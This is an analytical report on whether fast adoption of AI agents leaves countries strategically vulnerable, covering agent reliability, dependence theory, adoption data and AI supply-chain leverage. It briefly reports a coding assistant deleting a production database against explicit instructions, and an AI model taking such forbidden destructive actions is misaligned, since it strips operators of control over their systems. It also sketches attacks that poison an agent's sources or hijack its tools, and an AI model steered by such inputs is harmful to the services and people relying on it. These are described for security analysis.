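# Does Rapid AI Agent Integration Make Leading Adopters More Strategically Vulnerable?

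## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems through tools and credentials. A chatbot asked about unpaid invoices drafts a reminder, while an agent with access to the accounts and the mail server finds the invoices, writes and sends the reminders, and updates the ledger. Governments, armies, utilities and firms now use agents for this kind of work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), security guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, reports that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

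Some countries are adopting AI agents much faster than others, and people who think about national power disagree on how this affects them. Mahmood (2026) wrote for the America First Policy Institute, an American think tank, that rapid adoption can make firms more productive, government agencies more efficient and soldiers more lethal. An older worry about digital armed forces is that the technology that makes a force stronger also gives its enemies something to break, which the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls the capability/vulnerability paradox. The question is whether this also applies to AI agents, so that the countries adopting them fastest give their rivals a new way to hurt or coerce them.

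Adoption here means embedding agents, which is building them into a service so that its normal operation runs through them. A benefits office has embedded agents if they open, sort and settle its claims, but not if its staff only consult an assistant now and then. A leading adopter is a country that embeds agents earlier and more widely than its rivals, whether or not it makes the models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty top-ranked models come from them. Almost all other countries use such models through programming interfaces and cloud services, so a small rich state could be a leading adopter without having trained a model.

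### What an agent is and how it fails

There is no standard definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compared textbooks, research articles and company documents and found a different emphasis in each. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes a language model directing its own processes and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: how much a system perceives and changes its surroundings, how much it learns, how much it does without guidance, how well it pursues objectives, and whether its memory and intent remain coherent over time.

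An AI agent's security risk depends partly on what the software can reach, which *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, calls the agent's action space. ChatGPT, for example, can open a user's Google Drive only if the user switches on a Drive tool, gives it the login to use in a browser, or supplies access tokens to a tool that runs code. Autonomy is separate from access and depends on how someone configures the system. *ASTELD* (2026) applies a European classification that runs from level 1, where every action needs an instruction, to level 5, where no human oversees anything, and finds that the open-source agent OpenClaw reaches level 4. An agent with wide access and little autonomy, or the reverse, poses a different risk from one with a lot of both.

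A chatbot's user has to read its answer to benefit from it, so a person automatically sees every output before anything happens. Moving to agents removes this check. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) points out that an agent may take many actions before anyone looks. An agent also takes in material that no person selected, such as web pages, the results of running code, notes it stored earlier and messages from other agents. An attacker can use any of these channels.

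Ordinary automation has no such opening, or a much narrower one. A payroll program follows rules that a developer wrote, and the same input gives the same output. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent's plan comes from a probabilistic model while the work is under way and follows no fixed path. Agents are attractive because this lets them cope with a badly scanned form or a supplier's odd reply that no programmer foresaw. But it also disrupts the normal routine for dealing with faults, as Hayum and colleagues explain. Developers cannot write down in full what an agent will do, because its behaviour emerges from billions of parameters. When it goes wrong, no line of code explains why, and the only trace may be a subtly wrong answer. After the model is retrained, nobody can easily confirm that the flaw has gone or that the fix holds in other settings.

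Researchers have measured how much agents vary from one attempt to the next. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78 per cent of the tasks at least once and about 36 per cent all ten times, so its results varied on roughly two tasks in five. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. They score a task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04.

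Over those 24 months, accuracy rose but overall reliability improved only a little. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and does not always use the same one. Two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work, and the newest models did break rules less often than their predecessors. Still, a tool that works nine times in ten and fails unpredictably may do well when a person checks its output and badly when no one does.

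An AI agent with credentials can act on its mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that approves purchases and has broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit log shows normal activity by a trusted identity. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) say that most agent failures are "authority failures", meaning that someone let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. That may be an overstatement, given how the models themselves perform in reliability tests. But an agent's owner does determine much of the possible damage in advance by choosing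 what access to give it.

### Dependence, sensitivity and vulnerability

Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, distinguishes two senses of dependence. In the loose sense, one thing depends on another if the other affects it. In the strict sense, a country depends on something if it relies on it to meet a need and would be much worse off without it. Americans eat imported caviar, but the United States does not depend on it in the strict sense. A person with only one drugstore within fifty miles depends on it far more than someone with ten within walking distance depends on any of them. Alcohol affects all drinkers, but alcoholics find it much harder to stop. The strict sense is the one that matters for agents, and heavy use of them does not by itself show dependence in that sense.

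In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye supplied the standard terms for what happens when a link breaks. Sensitivity is how much a country loses at once, before it adapts. Vulnerability is how much it still loses after it has adapted as well as it can. In their example, two countries each import 35 per cent of their petroleum, and a price rise seems to hit them equally hard. One can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, while the other has no alternative. The two are equally sensitive, but the second is more vulnerable.

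Fallback capacity is the share of a service that an organisation can still deliver when its agents are unavailable or untrusted. Two tax offices might both use agents to process 80 per cent of returns. If the supplier withdrew the model overnight, both would be in the same trouble on the first morning. An office that had kept its trained staff and old rule-based software could process most returns again within a month, while one that had let the staff go and scrapped the software could not. An agent that still runs but whose output nobody can believe is about as much use as one that has stopped, so the definition covers both.

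Vulnerability also depends on how long a crisis lasts. An office that takes a month to recover is slightly vulnerable in a year-long trade dispute and very vulnerable in a ten-day war. Adapting "as well as it can" therefore has to mean adapting within the time the crisis allows.

Baldwin accepted the distinction but objected to calling mere sensitivity a kind of interdependence. He thought this blurred a word that for centuries had meant reliance that would be harmful to lose. He also thought it could mislead, citing a passage by the economist Richard Cooper, who used "sensitivity" for how sharply trade responds to changes abroad. Trade responds most sharply where a country can easily replace foreign goods with its own, which is also where losing the trade does the least harm. Similarly, a firm that moves its agents between five model suppliers whenever prices shift looks entangled with all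 five, but it doesn't depend on any of them.

Baldwin also drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1945 argued that a country's gains from trade are what make it dependent on trade. Its partner can take those gains away by ending the link. AI agents therefore create dependence if and only if they are useful.

Dependence can run both ways. Baldwin retells Norman Angell's story of two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and the other bailing. When the rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard, the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Leverage needs asymmetric dependence, meaning that one side would lose much more than the other if the relationship ended. Accidents such as a storm or a bad software update can also expose a vulnerability, but a vulnerability is strategic only if a rival can exploit it, at a time it chooses, for political or military gain.

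### Three claims that often travel together

Much writing on AI agents and national security treats three different claims as one. The submission by Siskind and colleagues is an example, though it is better argued than most. In a few pages it covers agents that malfunction and spread errors through connected systems, new openings for hostile instructions and poisoned data, and a Chinese military doctrine of degrading an enemy's decision-making before a conflict starts. These concerns are all reasonable, but they need different evidence.

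The claim that adopters suffer more accidents is about reliability, and it can be true without an enemy. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. More such incidents would harm adopters, but they would give a rival an advantage only if it could cause them or count on them happening at a useful moment. The number of accidents also needs to be compared with a baseline, since human clerks and old software make mistakes too.

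The claim that adopters have more points of attack is about security. The Australian Signals Directorate holds that every component of an agent system widens the attack surface, the set of places where an intruder can try to get in. That seems clearly right, but the number of openings is a poor measure of loss. Hayum and colleagues stress that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, depending on what their owners let them read, what they can change, and whether those changes can be reversed.

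The claim at issue is that fast adopters of AI agents end up worse off against a rival than slower adopters, which have problems of their own. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes the usual distinction between attacks on AI and attacks using AI. A country without agents has none for an intruder to hijack, but it still faces intruders who use them, and it may have to respond at human speed. A fast adopter could therefore have more accidents and a larger attack surface and still be better placed in a confrontation.

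A fast adopter's vulnerability can be compared with that of another country facing the same rival, or with what its own would have been had it adopted agents more slowly. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. A large economy might embed agents faster than its neighbours and stay much stronger than all of them, yet be easier to coerce than if it had moved more slowly. The second comparison is the useful one for a government choosing a pace.

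### The chain that a "yes" needs

For fast adoption to leave a country worse off against a rival, five things have to hold together:

1. Use becomes dependence. Agents have to become costly to do without, which heavy use does not guarantee.
2. A rival can reach what the country depends on. That may be the agents themselves or some part of the AI supply chain, which is everything an agent needs to run: chips, power, data centres, cloud services, models, data and connecting software.
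3. The damage is large and lasting, so that it outlives the first emergency measures.
4. The rival can turn the damage into advantage, by winning a concession, gaining time in a war or deterring the country from acting.
5. The gains from adoption do not make up for all this.

If any link in the chain breaks, the argument fails, at least for the service and rival in question. The same country might have an unbroken chain for its payment system but not for its power grid, or face one rival that controls a supplier and another that controls none.

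A scenario from Thapa and colleagues shows how much each link involves. A grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes on the network. A rival corrupts one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally correct, and a tired engineer accepts it, which puts stress on neighbouring systems. The rival has now reached something important. Whether the damage lasts depends on how quickly the engineers notice and whether they can run the grid without the assistant. Whether it becomes an advantage depends on what the rival wanted at the time and whether it could have chosen the timing.

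Hirschman's point makes the last link harder to establish than it looks. Suppose that agents raise a port's throughput from 100 to 130, and a rival then disables them. If throughput falls back to 100, the port is level with one that never adopted agents, and it has had several years of extra trade. The rival may still gain some influence by threatening to take away the extra 30. If throughput drops to 60 because the port's former planners and crane crews have gone, the port is worse off than one that never adopted agents, and it may stay that way until it trains new staff.

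## How far agents are embedded, and how use becomes dependence

The United Arab Emirates ranks first in Microsoft's regular estimates of AI use by country. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 per cent of people there aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The figure was 63.4 per cent in Singapore and 31.3 per cent in the United States, which makes many of the leading models but ranked 21st in use. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %*, reported second-quarter figures of 73.3 per cent in the UAE, 64.3 in Singapore and 33 in the United States, against a world average of 18.8. Ireland, France and Norway were each close to 50 per cent.

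### How Microsoft estimates use

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method, which multiplies three numbers:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The share of Microsoft users comes mainly from Windows computers whose owners let the company collect diagnostic data. The data cover visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and exclude people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. To estimate how many people have a PC or tablet, the researchers combine Microsoft's count of active devices with Windows' market share in each country. For the mobile factor, they assume that people split their AI use between phone and computer as they split the rest of their web browsing. Finally, they subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

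In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data. For these countries the researchers mix the national figure with the world average, giving the average more weight the fewer people share data. If 40 per cent of the users who share data in a country use AI, the world average is 16 per cent, and people there share data half as often as the average, the estimate before adjustments for devices and phones is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 16 = 28 per cent. The index therefore probably understates use in countries where people are keen on both AI and privacy. Data are also thin for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, so the index is a poor guide to how far the United States leads or trails its main rivals.

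The bigger problem is that the index measures use rather than embedding. A student who asks ChatGPT about an essay counts as a user, but a claims agent that runs overnight on a server adds nothing to the figure, because nobody visits a chatbot site. A country could therefore top the table without an agent in any essential service, or come 21st with agents running half its banks. The index also tracks wealth closely, with Misra and colleagues finding a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and income per head. Some of the apparent lead in AI reflects better access to computers and the internet.

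### Measures closer to embedding

Better measures exist, but they tend to cover a single country. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks firms which parts of their business use AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses from late 2025 and early 2026. About 18 per cent of firms, employing 32 per cent of workers, used AI in at least one business function. Of the firms using AI, 57 per cent used it in three functions or fewer, which leaves about 8 per cent of all firms using it in four or more. Only around a tenth of the businesses the Bureau approached replied, so these figures could be off if keen adopters were more or less likely to answer.

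Firms used AI most in sales and marketing (52 per cent of users), strategy (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent), and least in production, distribution and sourcing. A firm can survive a week without marketing copy, so a rival who wanted to cause a shortage would look for agents in production and distribution.

Adoption has kept rising. Just over 21 per cent of American businesses reported using AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, a trade news site that covered a government working paper. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it began asking about any business function, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). Longer trends need more care because part of any jump across that date comes from the change in the question.

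None of these surveys separates agents from assistants. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) tries to do so with an index built from public files on the code-sharing site GitHub that people write to configure agents for particular tasks. Someone who has written instructions for an agent to reconcile invoices has handed over the task, which a record of chatbot conversations can't show. The approach is good, but the index compares occupations rather than countries, so it doesn't yet give a national figure, and a public configuration file may be only an experiment.

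### National plans for agents

The UAE has the most explicit plan. In April 2026 its government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (2026) describes redesigning policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do, which is close to the definition of embedding. The government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change, their speed and their mastery of AI tools. These criteria do not include keeping a ministry able to work without agents.

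The announcement gives no rule for calculating the half. If every service counts equally, replacing a minor permit form adds as much to the total as replacing the visa system. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* (2026), the cabinet later left each ministry and federal body to set its own targets and indicators. At the same meeting, it approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees in agent tools.

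China's targets are larger and vaguer. The State Council's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a policy document on the "AI+" initiative, calls for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The passage doesn't define penetration. It could mean the share of people who own a phone with an AI assistant, the share of firms that use an agent, or the share of work that agents do. Because the target combines devices and agents, strong phone sales might largely meet it. The target shows that Beijing wants fast adoption, but it shows little about how dependent China would be if it succeeded.

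The United States has no comparable percentage. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the country's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed federal agencies and providers of critical infrastructure to build AI into their daily operations, and that more than 90 per cent of federal workers are using AI or plan to. That figure combines people who rely on AI with people who only plan to try it. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to offer commercial models to its roughly three million staff. Its AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support. The three million figure is again a measure of use, not dependence, and the project may not produce anything that units rely on.

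### What is already running

Much of the UAE's two-year plan is still preparation. In August 2026 more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that an official called the operational start, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), a wire story. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) reported that Dubai began a programme in October to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies. The federal cabinet approved FedAI, the shared platform on which ministries are to build and run their agents, only on 25 November. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among its first 17 partners. The plan was only seven months old in November, so the government still has time to decide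 how much of the old system to keep.

Agent use is much further along in software development. Microsoft counted 83,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025, and 2.3 million in March 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that users increasingly hand over whole pieces of work where they once asked questions, and that inside OpenAI the practice has spread well beyond programmers. As the study acknowledges, OpenAI is about as favourable a setting as possible, so the findings there give some idea of how work changes when there are few obstacles to adoption.

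Ordinary firms are more cautious. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed companies about agents in software engineering. The companies' production practices fell at levels 1 to 3 of the researchers' scale, and people in four companies described more advanced capabilities that were still experimental. The researchers trace this to a gap between what the agents can do and what the companies have the information and procedures to verify. The gap slows embedding, but it could close quickly if someone worked out an accepted way to approve agents for production.

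The evidence on infrastructure is harder to interpret. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses of AI in American critical infrastructure, from dashboards for industrial control systems to real-time management of electrical load and, recently, groups of agents that support decisions. An operator who loses a dashboard still has the instruments behind it, but one who loses automatic load management must immediately balance the load another way. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper proposing a resilience agenda, says that AI is becoming essential to running the grid, transport and communications. This seems to conflict with the Census finding that production and distribution use AI least. Both may be right, since the Census counts firms of every size and a few large utilities barely affect its results. But "AI" in a utility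 includes forecasting software that neither plans nor acts, so the Carnegie claim is not evidence that agents already run the grid.

On this evidence, it is easier to name sectors than countries that have embedded agents. Software development has done so, and some administration and infrastructure may be close behind. The UAE leads in use and ambition, and will be a leading adopter in the full sense if its plan works.

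### From use to dependence

Heavy use becomes dependence when going back to the old way gets slow or expensive. This can happen when an organisation loses staff and manual procedures, when skills fade, when the work outgrows what people can handle, or when the organisation rebuilds its other systems around the agent. Any of these reduces fallback capacity, and the organisation may not notice because its service keeps improving.

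Job losses are the easiest to see, and so far they are rare. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that AI had led to fewer jobs in only 2 per cent of firms, while 66 per cent of the firms using AI used it solely to help people with their tasks. Firms that had spread AI across more functions and invested more in it were more likely to report job cuts. After controlling for this, the paper found no significant link between job cuts and workers using AI for their own tasks. That fits the distinction between use and embedding, although the finding is a correlation and rests on a small number of firms that cut jobs. The firms that integrated AI most broadly also did better commercially, so they have good reason to continue.

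An organisation can lose its manual procedures even if it keeps its staff. Suppose a ministry redesigns its permit process so that an agent reads the application, checks six databases and drafts the decision, and a clerk reviews only the hard cases. Even if the ministry keeps and trains every clerk, they will have nothing to work with when the agent stops unless someone has maintained the old forms, checklists and screens. The UAE's training programme teaches staff to use agents, which they need in normal operation but which does not prepare them for an outage.

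The best-known evidence that skills fade comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI software to mark possible growths on the video during some colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that the doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, had got used to the software's prompts and become less attentive without them.

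The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways that the adjustments for age and sex missed. The centres were also busier, with 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and hurried doctors find less. Even with the software, detection in the later period was only 25.3 per cent, which is below the earlier rate without it. Since trials have generally found that such software raises detection, something besides fading skill probably changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts or whether doctors recover after a few weeks of practice. The study makes skill loss plausible, but it would be a mistake to apply its figure of six percentage points to other work.

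It's also unclear whether the loss of skill would be worse or milder with agents. The Polish doctors still held the instrument and looked at the screen in every examination. A claims officer whose agent settles cases from start to finish gets no practice, so the skill might fade faster. But much of what a claims officer knows is in a rulebook that someone can look up, whereas a doctor can't learn from a rulebook how to notice a flat growth at the edge of a picture.

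Agents can also create dependence in a less obvious way, by increasing the volume of work. People often want more of something when it gets cheaper. Microsoft argues that if AI lowers the cost of writing software and demand is elastic, organisations will build more of it. The same could happen to public services. If an agent answers a planning query in two minutes, people will send queries they would not have bothered to send when the answer took six weeks. After a few years the office may receive three times as many queries, and its original staff could handle only a third of them, even if none had left or lost their skills. Speed can also create dependence. A process that agents run in seconds attracts customers and partner systems that expect an answer in seconds, and a correct answer several days later may be useless to them.

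Connections between systems are probably the hardest thing to reverse. The UAE cabinet's April decisions also included a policy of collecting data once and sharing it across government, and a single federal model for services to replace what Dubai Media Office calls fragmented approaches. These reforms are sensible, but if a ministry wanted to go back to its own system, other government bodies would still send and expect data in the new form. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. They expect that reversing course on AI will become prohibitively costly as models and infrastructure grow together.

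There are two reasons to doubt that adopting agents makes offices steadily more dependent. Most large offices lost their paper procedures to ordinary software long before agents existed, so agents may have had little fallback capacity left to destroy. An agent may also be easier to replace than the software before it. Its instructions are partly in plain language, and a model from another supplier can often follow them after some testing, whereas moving an old rule-based system to a new vendor can take years. How quickly an office could switch in practice depends on whether it has tested a second model on its own cases.

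### A worked example: the cost of losing agents for ten days

An office receives 1,000 cases a day. Agents handle 800 of them, and the remaining staff can handle up to 300 without agents, a fallback capacity of 30 per cent. If the agents stop, 700 cases a day go undone, and after ten days the backlog is 7,000. In general, the backlog is the number of days without agents multiplied by the number of cases a day that staff cannot handle.

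| Cases a day without agents | Fallback capacity | Backlog after 3 days | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15% | 2,550 | 8,500 | 25,500 |
| 300 | 30% | 2,100 | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| 600 | 60% | 1,200 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| 900 | 90% | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the agents return at their old rate of 800 cases a day and staff keep working at their limit of 300, the office clears 1,100 cases a day while 1,000 new ones arrive. At a gain of 100 a day, the backlog from a ten-day outage takes another 70 days to clear. If the supplier lets the office double its agents' output to 1,600, the backlog is gone in about eight days. An office can scale up agents in an afternoon, which it can't do with clerks. But the office needs its supplier most in the week after the supplier has failed, because a fast recovery depends on that extra capacity.

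Now suppose the staff's capacity is no longer fixed, because the office can recall former clerks and restore old software. One office gets from 300 cases a day back to 1,000 in ten days, adding 70 a day. Another takes a hundred days, adding 7 a day. Each leaves 700 cases undone on the first day, so in Keohane and Nye's terms they are equally sensitive. After ten days the fast office has a backlog of 3,850 cases and the slow one 6,685, close to the 7,000 it would have without rebuilding. After a hundred days without the agents, the fast office's backlog is still 3,850, while the slow one's has reached 35,350.

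A country that expects short, sudden crises should therefore spend on standing capacity. One that fears a long embargo can manage with less if it keeps good records, a list of retired staff and a training course. Countries near a conflict may face both kinds of crisis, and strikes have already hit data centres in the Gulf.

The example also assumes that the agents simply stop. If the office instead finds that someone has tampered with them, it has to recheck their past decisions. If the tampering went unnoticed for five days, there are 4,000 of these. Adding the 7,000 cases that arrive and wait during a ten-day shutdown brings the total to 11,000. The old decisions may be the worse part, since people have already received the money or the permit.

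Cases also differ in urgency. Suppose 100 of each day's 1,000 cases are urgent, such as a payment for someone with no other income. Staff who can handle 300 a day could deal with every urgent case and let the rest wait, which most people would hardly call a crisis. But they need to know which cases are urgent, and sorting is one of the first jobs that offices give to agents. If staff have to take cases in the order they arrive, after ten days they will have handled 3,000, about 300 of them urgent, and about 700 urgent cases will still be waiting. Doubling the staff's capacity to 600 a day would cut that backlog to about 400. A simple rule for spotting urgent cases without the agents, such as a box on the form, would eliminate it even at 300 a day.

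## Leverage held by suppliers of chips, cloud services and models

An office can lose its AI agents for ten days because the supplier withdraws the service, by choice or on a government's orders. This requires no cyberattack or physical damage, and it may be legal.

### From trade to power

Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade increases a country's power in two ways. The supply effect comes from the goods it imports, such as fuel for an army. The influence effect arises when a trading partner would lose much more than the country would if the trade ended, which gives the partner a reason to make concessions before any trade is cut off. The economist Barry Eichengreen credits the book with founding the field now called geoeconomics and notes that almost everyone ignored it at the time.

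Two countries can depend to very different degrees on the trade between them. If it is worth 10 billion dollars a year, it is 2 per cent of total trade for a country that trades 500 billion, but 20 per cent for one that trades 50 billion. Hirschman's main example was Germany in the 1930s, which bought farm produce from its south-eastern neighbours at prices no other customer would match. The exporters could not easily switch to other buyers, so they had good reason to press their governments to stay friendly with Berlin. A ministry that relies on a foreign company's AI agents would have a similar reason to urge caution in a dispute with that company's government.

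Hirschman looked mostly at pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argued that much of the leverage in the modern economy comes from networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than anyone else. Hubs grow because newcomers join where others already are. The bank messaging service SWIFT, based near Brussels, linked roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted to make payment messages cheaper and safer, and did not intend the network to become a tool of coercion, as it later did.

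A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require few hubs, physical or legal control over them, and domestic laws that let the government give the necessary orders. The United States and its European allies together could do both with SWIFT. The United States could watch internet communications but had no legal means of cutting other countries off. The targets must also lack a quick substitute, so most commodities with many sellers give nobody this power.

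AI models fit the theory less well than SWIFT does. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry can change its model without anyone else changing theirs. The model market is concentrated because models are expensive to build, but that expense does little to stop customers from switching. Surveillance, however, may be easier with agents than with payments, because a payment message contains a name and a sum, while an agent's working record can include case files, internal emails and plans. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that American providers hold, even on servers abroad.

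### Who controls each layer

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs and Austria's defence ministry, examines much of the AI supply chain and finds near-monopolies at each layer. The table combines its figures for the physical layers with an estimate for cloud services in 2025 from the market analyst Synergy Research Group and the ranking of models in *Sovereign by necessity?*. The last column is a rough judgement of how soon a cut-off would affect a user.

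| Layer | Concentration | Governments that can cut it off | When users feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China refines about 90% | China | Months, as stocks run down |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, a Dutch firm, supplies almost all lithography machines | The Netherlands, and the United States through parts and pressure | Years |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, makes about 92% | Taiwan, and the United States through its export rules | Months to years |
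| Designing AI chips | Nvidia and AMD lead | The United States | Months to years |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold a little over 60% | The United States | Minutes to days |
| Leading models | American and Chinese firms make all of the top 50 | The United States and China | Minutes to days, unless the user has a copy |

The TSMC figure comes from a 2021 study, before the company opened its first Arizona factory, so it probably overstates how much of the work happens in Taiwan. The newest processes are still there. Taiwan has a motive to keep them because its importance to the world's chip supply raises the economic cost of an invasion.

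The United States appears in five of the six rows, in two of them because its rules apply to foreign companies. Because ASML's machines contain American parts, the United States can press the Dutch government to refuse export licences for China by threatening to withhold those parts. It has also changed its rules so that they apply to some foreign-made equipment with any American content at all. China can restrict rare earth exports without anyone else's cooperation. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Some carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and China and the United States then negotiated a relaxation.

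Supply cutoffs also take effect at different speeds in each layer. A cloud provider can close an account in minutes, but a country that stops receiving chips keeps the ones it has. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, just enough for its needs, and a tenth of the remaining chips wear out each year. If its demand for computing grows by half every year, it can meet 60 per cent of its needs after one year and 36 per cent after two. If demand grows by only a tenth a year, it can still meet about 82 per cent after one year and 67 per cent after two. A chip embargo therefore harms a fast adopter more than a slow one, but it takes effect too slowly to decide a short crisis.

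### Different adopters, different suppliers

Most of the companies the United States depends on for models, cloud services and chip designs are American. Its foreign exposure is to Taiwanese chip factories and Chinese mineral refineries, and China is the only U.S. rival with much leverage over either.

China has its own models and cloud companies but lacks the best chips and the machines to make them. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In January 2026 it opened the way to case-by-case sales of the stronger H200. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026),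 an essay from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, describes Washington as having "repeatedly about-faced" on chips. Repeated reversals make a threat less credible and make it hard for customers to plan.

The controls have hurt China's AI development without stopping it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Yet Chinese companies still train models close to the best American ones. Späth describes how Chinese chipmakers combine several passes on older machines to get similar results, at higher cost and with less reliability. Späth also describes how former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have rebuilt one of the company's most advanced machines, though it was unclear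 in June 2026 whether it fully worked. All of this would be happening however quickly China embedded agents, because the controls exploit a dependence on foreign chips that is older than agents. Faster adoption only increases the harm the controls do.

The UAE relies on foreign suppliers for nearly everything its AI agents run on. Since October 2023 it has needed American licences for advanced AI chips. That December, the head of G42, the company at the centre of the country's AI plans, told the *Financial Times* that the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in a deal that the American and Emirati governments backed. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

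This is one of the clearest examples of Hirschman's influence effect in AI. The United States changed a leading adopter's choice of suppliers without cutting off any existing supply. It is less clear whether the UAE ended up worse off. The UAE gave up Chinese equipment but got chips, investment and a close relationship with the country that makes most of the best models. However, it lost some freedom to play the United States and China off against each other, and the next request may be harder to refuse because more of its government will depend on American technology.

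Singapore also depends on foreign chips and models, but it uses models from both the United States and China. AI Singapore, a national programme, has built versions of its language model for South-East Asia on open models from Google and Meta, and in late 2025 it released one built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If either Washington or Beijing cut off new models, Singapore could still turn to the other country's, but it would have no such choice with chips.

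AI companies also restrict access to their models. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China, which it had never officially served. Within days Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies were offering affected developers free credits and help with moving. Anthropic went further in September 2025, barring companies more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group could thus lose its agents. Neither ban won a concession from Beijing. Both companies had limited aims, and a ban would be a weak tool for larger ones when customers can move to a domestic rival in a week.

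### When a supplier disconnects one official

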